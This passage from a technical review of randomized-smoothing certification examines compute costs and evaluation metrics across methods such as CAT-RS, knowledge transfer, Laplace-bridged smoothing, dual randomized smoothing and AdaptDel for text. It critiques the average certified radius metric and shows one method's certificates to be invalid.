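|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 10.10 | 22.67 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| SmoothAdv | 5.60 | 5.62 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
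| Consistency | 14.99 | 19.32 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| SmoothMix | 11.72 | 11.79 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| CAT-RS | 30.45 | 7.12 | 4.28 | 0.76 |

Every method puts more relative weight on easy images than Gaussian augmentation does, and CAT-RS does so by design. But the ratio doesn't track the ACR closely. Consistency regularization has a lower ratio than SmoothAdv but a higher ACR, so favouring easy images can't be the only source of the gains.

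### Reaching a leading ACR by favouring easy images

The main experiment of Sun and colleagues tests whether a method that openly favours easy images can match the best ones. They began with Gaussian augmentation, using four noise samples per image on CIFAR-10 and the standard 150 epochs, and made three changes after epoch 60 or 70:

1. Discard hard images. The program runs 100 noisy copies of each training image through the network and drops the image for good if fewer than 40% are correct (50% at σ = 0.25). This removed 9% of the training set at σ = 0.25, 20% at σ = 0.50 and 42% at σ = 1.00.
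2. Show easy images more often. Every ten epochs, the program estimates each image's certified radius from 16 noisy copies and draws images with larger radii more frequently.
3. Look for harder noise. For each noisy copy that the network gets right, an attack of three to six steps changes the noise until the network gets it wrong. The attack keeps the length of the noise vector fixed, because Gaussian noise has the same probability density at all vectors of equal length.

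The resulting networks had average certified radii of 0.564, 0.760 and 0.844 at the three noise levels, against 0.562, 0.757 and 0.815 for CAT-RS, the best earlier method in the comparison. Over three repeated runs, the means were 0.561, 0.759 and 0.843. The two methods are therefore about equal at the two lower noise levels, and the new method is clearly ahead only at σ = 1.00. On ImageNet, without the second change, its gain over Gaussian augmentation was between 85% and 97% of the best earlier method's gain.

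Sun and colleagues don't report training hours. Their CIFAR-10 networks take about as much compute as 9 to 13 Gaussian runs, based on pass counts and assuming the attack always uses all its steps. That is less than CAT-RS takes but several times more than consistency regularization, so the experiment doesn't show that a high ACR can be reached without extra compute.

Their tests of the separate changes complicate the argument. The table shows certified accuracy in percent at σ = 0.50.

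| Training | ACR | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, four noise samples | 0.562 | 68.7 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 4.8 |
| Discarding only | 0.627 | 68.4 | 49.5 | 29.0 | 7.0 |
| Reweighting only | 0.662 | 68.1 | 50.3 | 31.7 | 9.2 |
| Discarding and reweighting | 0.672 | 68.5 | 51.0 | 32.4 | 9.3 |
| Attack only | 0.701 | 63.4 | 49.1 | 34.5 | 16.5 |
| All three | 0.760 | 59.3 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 23.0 |

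Discarding a fifth of the training images and showing the easiest ones more often lowered certified accuracy by only 0.2 points at radius 0 and raised it at all the other radii. Most of the lost accuracy appears only when the attack is added. So at this noise level, ignoring hard images in training barely affects how many test images the network classifies correctly. The harm is greater at σ = 1.00, where discarding alone lowers accuracy at radius 0 from 51.5% to 46.8%.

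Adding attack steps lowers accuracy at small radii and raises it at large ones. Going from two steps to ten at σ = 0.50 lowered accuracy at radius 0 from 66.2% to 54.1% and raised it at radius 1.75 from 14.5% to 24.6%. The ACR peaked at six steps. A user who cared only about radius 1.75 would choose ten steps, and one who cared mostly about plain accuracy would choose two or none.

### Measures that could replace the ACR

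When the number of noisy copies is fixed, Sun and colleagues suggest reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius across all noise levels. This suits a user who chooses a radius first and then looks for the best network for it. The table applies this measure to their CIFAR-10 results, taking the highest figure among σ = 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00 in each case. Gaussian augmentation again uses four noise samples.

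| Method | r = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 81.3 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 34.0 | 23.8 | 13.1 | 6.0 | 2.3 |
| Consistency | 75.8 | 67.4 | 57.5 | 46.0 | 35.9 | 22.9 | 16.6 | 11.6 |
| MACER | 78.7 | 68.3 | 55.9 | 42.1 | 34.0 | 23.8 | 18.6 | 13.8 |
| SmoothAdv | 73.4 | 65.6 | 57.0 | 47.5 | 33.7 | 24.0 | 18.4 | 13.4 |
| SmoothMix | 77.1 | 67.6 | 56.8 | 45.0 | 37.6 | 26.4 | 18.6 | 13.6 |
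| CAT-RS | 76.3 | 68.1 | 58.8 | 48.2 | 38.5 | 27.1 | 19.3 | 14.2 |
| Sun and colleagues | 76.6 | 69.1 | 59.3 | 48.3 | 38.9 | 29.0 | 20.6 | 16.1 |

These figures support the defenders of methods that use more training compute. Gaussian augmentation leads only at radius 0. At radius 0.5 every other method beats it by 6 to 9 points, and at radius 2.0 the others certify about three times as many images. Even Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made progress at large radii.

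The same figures also weaken the case for this replacement. The network that Sun and colleagues built to show the ACR's flaws has the best score at every radius from 0.25 up. The replacement shows the loss of plain accuracy, which the ACR does not, but otherwise it too favours a method that discards hard images.

Higher certified accuracy doesn't show which people or classes a classifier still fails on. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that has a high ACR but never learns to recognize certain faces. A system could also certify more faces overall and still fail on the same people every time. Results for each class or group of users would reveal these failures.

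They also propose publishing the whole distribution of p_A, measured with about 100,000 noisy copies of each image. One network is better than another at the same noise level if, at every threshold from 0.5 to 1, it has more images with p_A above that threshold. Often neither network is better at every threshold, and the choice then depends on the radius. At σ = 0.50, CAT-RS beats SmoothMix at every threshold, but the network of Sun and colleagues is the worst of all below 0.75 and among the best near 1.

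The distribution also lets users predict results for fewer copies without running the network again. Suppose a small device can process only 100 copies per image, with α = 0.01, and the target is a radius of 0.5 at σ = 1.00. An image then needs a p_A of about 0.81. In the network of Sun and colleagues, 31.6% of test images reach that level, and this is the expected certified accuracy.

### Practice since the critique

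Researchers kept using the ACR after the critique. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* claims the best results so far in both certified accuracy and ACR. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) analyses how certified accuracy falls when certification uses fewer noisy copies, and treats both measures as important. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet make a system secure, and says that practitioners have no clear criteria for judging certification schemes.

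*Dual Randomized Smoothing*, by three of the four people who wrote the critique, reports certified accuracy at each radius in its main results. Its method chooses a noise level for each image, which Sun and colleagues had recommended so that results would not depend on one fixed σ. On CIFAR-10 it improves on an earlier method of this kind by 16% to 20% in relative terms at radii from 0.5 to 1.0, but has lower accuracy at radius 0 (70.5% against 76.5%), a loss that the ACR alone would not have shown. In one experiment, the method sends each image to one of two specialized networks. The network for images that need heavy noise is the one Sun and colleagues trained to discredit the ACR, chosen because it had the best certified accuracy at large radii.

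## Can noise training be shortened, reused or skipped?

One noise-trained network can transfer its robustness to others, and a large pretrained network may need only a few GPU-hours of training on noise. Skipping noise training has so far either required more compute at certification or produced invalid certificates. For text classifiers, however, noise can reduce the compute needed for training, because the noise that suits them deletes words and shorter texts take less compute to process.

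### Copying a robust network

In 2022, Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati, in *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer*, proposed a method they call Certified Robustness Transfer. It starts with a robust base classifier, the teacher, and trains a new network, the student, to give the same answers. For each image, the program draws one noise sample, runs the noisy image through both networks, and updates the student to bring its class probabilities closer to the teacher's:

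L = (1/n) Σ ‖F_teacher(xⱼ + δⱼ) − F_student(xⱼ + δⱼ)‖₂

Here n is the number of images in the batch. The loss doesn't use true labels, and the method needs no attack. The teacher runs only a forward pass, so with two networks of equal size each image takes 4 units of compute, compared with 3 for Gaussian augmentation. The students train for 200 epochs, so the whole run takes 1.8 times as much compute as a Gaussian run.

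The student's certificate is as sound as any other because it comes from sampling the student itself. Its radius depends on how often its predictions match the teacher's on noisy copies of an image. If they differ on a share q of the copies, the student's p_A is at least the teacher's minus q. At σ = 0.25, a teacher with a p_A of 0.99 has a radius of 0.58, and a student that differs on 1% of the copies has a radius of at least 0.51. The paper's own theoretical bound is much weaker. Even for a perfect copy of the teacher, it guarantees only that the student's probability for the true class is at least zero.

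Vaishnavi and colleagues trained a ResNet-110 teacher on CIFAR-10 with SmoothMix, which took 19.0 hours on one NVIDIA Titan V. They then transferred the teacher's robustness to students with three newer architectures at σ = 0.25. The fairest comparison is with the 200-epoch SmoothMix column, where SmoothMix trains for as many epochs as the students.

| Network | Hours, SmoothMix | Hours, transfer | ACR, SmoothMix | ACR, SmoothMix, 200 epochs | ACR, transfer |
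|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-29 | 45.2 | 4.8 | 0.516 | 0.528 | 0.558 |
| DLA | 35.6 | 3.5 | 0.551 | 0.559 | 0.554 |
| RegNetX | 15.4 | 3.4 | 0.538 | 0.547 | 0.564 |

Transfer was 8 times faster on average. All three students had higher ACRs than the same networks trained with SmoothMix on its usual schedule. When SmoothMix also ran for 200 epochs, it did slightly better than transfer on DLA but not on the other two. Vaishnavi and colleagues put the total saving for the three networks at 88%, which excludes the teacher's 19.0 hours of training. Including those hours reduces the saving to 68%. A single ResNeXt-29 or DLA student saves more than 30 hours, which is more than the teacher took to train. A RegNetX student saves only 12 hours, so two are needed to make up for the teacher's training time.

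Recovering the compute spent on the teacher takes many more students if the alternative is consistency regularization, which takes twice the compute of a Gaussian run. Each student then saves only 0.2 Gaussian runs, so it takes nine students to recover the compute for a teacher that was itself trained with consistency regularization. If 150 epochs were enough to train each student, it would take three students.

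Higher scores are a better reason to use transfer in that case. Students of a ResNet-110 teacher trained with consistency regularization reached ACRs of 0.557, 0.565 and 0.558, compared with 0.528, 0.547 and 0.534 for the same architectures trained directly with consistency regularization. The longer schedule probably accounts for about 0.01 of each gain, judging by its effect on SmoothMix. These students also did as well as those of the SmoothMix teacher, which takes nearly five times as much compute to train, so using the more compute-intensive teacher seems unnecessary at this noise level.

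A student can also become the next teacher. In a chain of three transfers, from ResNet-110 to ResNeXt-29 to DLA to RegNetX, the students' ACRs were 0.558, 0.570 and 0.559, so errors didn't build up. A company that regularly replaces its classifier could spread the compute used to train the first teacher over all the later networks, at least while the data and the noise level stay the same.

### Learning from a smaller teacher

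If no robust network exists yet, developers can train a small one first and transfer its robustness to a larger one. On CIFAR-10, Vaishnavi and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 with SmoothMix and used it to teach a ResNet-110. The two steps together took 10.1 hours, compared with 19.0 hours for training the ResNet-110 directly with SmoothMix, and the ACR fell only from 0.550 to 0.540.

The same approach failed on ImageNet. The table gives ACRs at σ = 0.50, measured on 500 test images, for a ResNet-18 teacher and a ResNet-50 student.

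| Training method | ResNet-18 teacher | ResNet-50 student | ResNet-50 trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 0.684 | 0.820 |
| MACER | 0.574 | 0.576 | 0.653 |
| SmoothMix | 0.653 | 0.661 | 0.799 |

Each student was about as robust as its teacher, but 12% to 17% less robust than the larger network trained without a teacher. Vaishnavi and colleagues conclude that transfer remains effective on ImageNet because the students match their teachers. But all three students score below the 0.720 that the MACER paper reports for a ResNet-50 trained with plain Gaussian augmentation. Gaussian augmentation also takes less compute, because transfer needs the same update of the large network plus the teacher's training and forward passes. The figures come from different papers, but the gap is wide enough that a small teacher looks like a bad choice here.

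The likely cause is that the loss contains no label, so even a student that could outperform its teacher is trained to copy the teacher's mistakes. This does little harm on CIFAR-10, because ResNet-20 is nearly as good as ResNet-110. The same effect appeared with a stronger ImageNet network, RegNetX-4.0G. It reached an ACR of 0.788 as the student of a ResNet-50 teacher with an ACR of 0.799, but 0.877 when trained directly with SmoothMix.

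The MACER result for the directly trained ResNet-50 came from the developers' code. It is close to Liu and colleagues' result and far below the 0.831 that the developers reported.

### Pretraining once and adapting many times

Salman and colleagues' pretraining on shrunken ImageNet images is another way to share compute between networks. Each CIFAR-10 network then trains for 30 epochs instead of 150, which cuts its compute by 80%. Whether this repays the pretraining, which takes as much compute as 56 Gaussian runs, depends on how expensive the full training would have been:

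| Method for the CIFAR-10 networks | Full training, in Gaussian runs | 30 epochs, in Gaussian runs | Networks needed to repay the pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv, m = 8, T = 10 | 61 | 12 | 2 |
| SmoothAdv, m = 2, T = 10 | 15 | 3 | 5 |
| Consistency, m = 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 35 |

These numbers apply only if all the networks can start from the same pretrained one. If each noise level needs its own pretraining, that many networks must be trained at each level to make up for the computation pretraining adds. Pretraining also gives the network more than a million extra images to learn from, so it may be worth doing for accuracy even when it doesn't reduce total computation.

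### A certificate from a single clean image

Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2026, is meant to certify networks that have never seen noise. It replaces the 100,000 noisy copies of an image with a calculation from the clean image:

1. The program runs the clean image through the network once and computes the Jacobian of the features before the last layer with respect to the pixels.
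2. It assumes that the features change in proportion to the noise. The network's logits under noise then follow an approximately normal distribution, whose mean is the clean image's logits and whose covariance comes from the Jacobian and σ. The covariance also includes a term for uncertainty about the last layer's weights.
3. It replaces this distribution with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. The formula for this replacement is known as the Laplace bridge.
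4. It draws 100,000 lists from the Dirichlet distribution and counts how often the top class has the largest probability. It turns the count into a confidence bound and a radius, as in ordinary certification.

Drawing from a Dirichlet distribution is much faster than running a network. On an A100 GPU, certification took 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 9.8, and 10.8 seconds per ImageNet image instead of 123.5. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a single-board computer, certification time for a compact network fell from 691 seconds to 1.4.

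The reported certified accuracies are also much higher than with ordinary smoothing. The table lists them in percent at σ = 0.50, for ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and a vision transformer on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Certification | Trained on noise | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Sampling | no | 8.4 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Sampling | yes | 63.4 | 51.8 | 41.4 | 21.8 |
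| CIFAR-10 | Laplace bridge | no | 85.4 | 83.4 | 81.1 | 75.2 |
| ImageNet | Sampling | no | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet | Sampling | yes | 56.5 | 52.7 | 45.4 | 34.6 |
| ImageNet | Laplace bridge | no | 67.0 | 62.5 | 58.2 | 46.5 |

The first and third rows contradict each other, although they concern networks with the same architecture, noise-free training and noise level. When the program runs noisy copies through the network, the true class wins a clear majority on 8.4% of the test images. The Laplace-bridge calculation puts this share at 85.4%. For at least 77% of the images, the calculation therefore gives a majority that sampling does not find, so its figures can't be valid certificates for the smoothed classifier.

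Two of the approximations can explain the error. The second step is reasonable only for small noise, as Lin and colleagues state in their derivation. But at σ = 0.50 the noise moves a CIFAR-10 image a distance of about 28, and the Jacobian at the clean image gives little information about how the network behaves that far away.

The third step can also turn an uncertain prediction into a nearly certain one. Suppose there are ten classes, the top class's logit is 10 higher than every other, and noise gives each logit an independent standard deviation of 10. Under this normal distribution, the top class has the highest logit only about 34% of the time, so no radius can be certified. The formula for the Dirichlet distribution gives the top class a parameter of 19.8 and each other class 0.009. The top class then has the highest probability in practically every draw, and the reported radius is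 about 1.9, close to the largest possible.

Lin and colleagues prove that the Dirichlet distribution is close to the one it replaces when the covariance of the logits is small. Their proof doesn't cover the assumption that features change in proportion to the noise, and the procedure doesn't subtract any approximation error from p_A. The confidence bound in the last step accounts only for the random error in drawing from the Dirichlet distribution. More draws reduce that error, but they don't correct any difference between the Dirichlet distribution and the network's real votes.

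The Jacobian calculation does not certify a different classifier either. The radius formula holds because p_A is an average of a fixed network's votes over Gaussian noise, which limits how fast p_A can change as the image changes. A probability calculated from the Jacobian at one point has no such limit.

Training on noise slightly lowered the method's reported certified accuracy. Lin and colleagues suggest that such training makes their approximation less accurate. With a sound certificate, noise training should raise certified accuracy a great deal, as it does in the rows for sampling. The method removes the compute for noise training and most of the compute for certification, but it also loses the guarantee.

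### Removing the noise before classification

Another way to use a classifier trained on clean images is to first pass each noisy copy through a pretrained diffusion model, which removes most of the noise in a single pass. The certificate remains valid because the two networks together count as the base classifier. Training takes less compute, but certification takes more because every copy must go through both networks. On CIFAR-10, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* reports that certifying an image with 10,000 copies takes 14 seconds on an RTX 4090, about as long as Cohen and colleagues needed for 100,000 copies on an older card.

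Some training still helps, because the denoised images differ from clean ones. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* found that adding and then removing noise changed a sample of 3,000 CIFAR-10 images more as σ grew. The paper proposes training the classifier with noise chosen by an attack to make the denoised image as misleading as possible, which brings back part of the computation required for adversarial training.

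Ordinary fine-tuning can be very short. On ImageNet, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* fine-tuned a classifier with 305 million parameters for one epoch on 2% of the training images, after adding noise to the images and removing it. This took 5.6 GPU-hours and raised certified accuracy from 67.8% to 74.0% at radius 0 and from 40.4% to 48.0% at radius 1.0. The run could be this short only because others had already pretrained the classifier and the diffusion model. The compute used for that pretraining is shared with every other use of those networks.

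### Choosing the noise level for each image

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* uses that fine-tuning in a larger system that adds far more training than it saves. For each image, a second network, the noise estimator, selects one of a few noise levels for the classifier. The certificate requires this choice to stay the same everywhere within the certified radius, so the program also smooths the estimator, with its own noise, and reports the smaller of the two networks' radii.

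The estimator has to learn from examples of the right choice. To produce them, the program certifies every training image at each candidate noise level, using 100 noisy copies instead of the usual 100,000. The estimator then trains on noisy images with consistency regularization, so this method adds a second round of noise training. These are the GPU-hours on RTX 4090 cards:

| Step | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
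|---|---|---|
| Finding the best noise level for each training image | 6.0 | 5,402 |
| Training the estimator | 2.5 | 504 |
| Running the estimator on the training images | 1.5 | at least 9.9 |
| Fine-tuning the classifier | 1.0 | 5.6 |

On CIFAR-10, the main experiment ran the first two steps twice, for a total of 19.5 GPU-hours. On ImageNet, one round took about 5,900 GPU-hours, roughly 20 times what Cohen and colleagues needed for a ResNet-50 on slower GPUs. The paper's ImageNet total of 115.8 hours is elapsed time, and the first step ran on 128 GPUs at once.

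Finding the best noise levels accounts for 91% of the total GPU time on ImageNet. Each training image takes about 15 GPU-seconds because every noisy copy has to go through a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and then through the classifier. Tests on CIFAR-10 suggest that much of this computation is unnecessary, since an estimator trained on a fifth of the images did almost as well as one trained on all of them. A smaller estimator, a ResNet-20, also did almost as well. If training on a fifth of the images worked similarly on ImageNet, finding the noise levels would take about 1,100 GPU-hours.

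The extra training doesn't raise certified accuracy at every radius. On ImageNet, the paper compares its system with the same pretrained networks at a fixed noise level, without any fine-tuning:

| Noise level | Fine-tuned | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, σ = 0.50 | no | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| Fixed, σ = 1.00 | no | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
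| Chosen per image | no | 67.8 | 54.6 | 40.4 | 28.0 | 15.6 |
| Chosen per image | yes | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

At every radius in the table, one of the two fixed noise levels does better than the system that chooses its noise level, although neither needed training. The advantage of the choosing system is that it covers the whole range. It stays within five points of the σ = 0.50 classifier up to radius 1.5 and certifies 17% of images at radius 2.0, where that classifier certifies none. A user who knows which radius matters would do better with a fixed noise level and could save the 5,900 GPU-hours. The choosing system also takes 60% longer to certify a CIFAR-10 image than a fixed-noise system.

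### Noise that makes training faster

Adding Gaussian noise to an image leaves the number of pixels unchanged, so a noisy image takes as much compute as a clean one. A smoothed text classifier can instead delete words at random and take a vote over the shortened texts. The certificate then covers a number of word edits (insertions, deletions and substitutions) instead of a distance. This works because two texts that differ in a few words often become identical after the deletions. For example, if the program deletes 90% of the words, three particular words all disappear 73% of the time.

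*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) varies the deletion rate with the length of the text. It deletes at least 90% of the words, and more in texts of above-average length, so that a long text keeps about as many words as an average one. For IMDB film reviews, that is about 23 words out of 231. A variant, AdaptDel+, searches for the best number of words to keep in each range of text lengths.

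They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on four datasets using A100 cards. The table gives the hours for a whole training run, calculated from the published number of epochs and seconds per epoch.

| Dataset | No smoothing | Masking 90% | Deleting 90% | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 52.2 | 104.2 | 38.9 | 42.6 | 78.7 |
| IMDB | 2.2 | 5.7 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
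| SpamAssassin | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| LUN | 2.2 | 4.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

AdaptDel trained faster than the ordinary classifier on every dataset because its training texts were shorter. A comparison with masking confirms this. Masking replaces words with a placeholder, so the text stays the same length, and an epoch took about as long as without smoothing, or longer.

The saving over a whole run is smaller than the saving per epoch. An AdaptDel epoch was 3.5 to 6.3 times as fast as an ordinary one, but networks trained on shortened texts needed more epochs. Training continued until the validation loss had not improved for 25 epochs. On Yelp, AdaptDel needed 155 epochs and the ordinary classifier 30, so the whole run was 1.2 times as fast. On the other datasets, it was 1.8 to 3.3 times as fast.

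Huang and colleagues say that AdaptDel+ takes about as long to train as deletion at a fixed rate, which they estimate is two to three times as fast as training the ordinary classifier. For AdaptDel+, that speedup holds at best per epoch. Its full training run took longer than ordinary training on Yelp and IMDB, and the search for the number of words to keep added 8 to 12 hours on each dataset. On SpamAssassin, the search took 8 hours and the training took 15 minutes.

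Deleting so many words also lowers accuracy, by an amount that depends on the task. With AdaptDel, accuracy fell from 69% to 57% on Yelp, where the classifier predicts a rating from one to five stars, and from 93% to 88% on IMDB. On SpamAssassin and LUN, a dataset of unreliable news, it fell by about one point or less. For tasks like these two, smoothing by deletion reduces training compute without adding compute at another stage. It also speeds up certification, because the 5,000 copies of each text are shorter.
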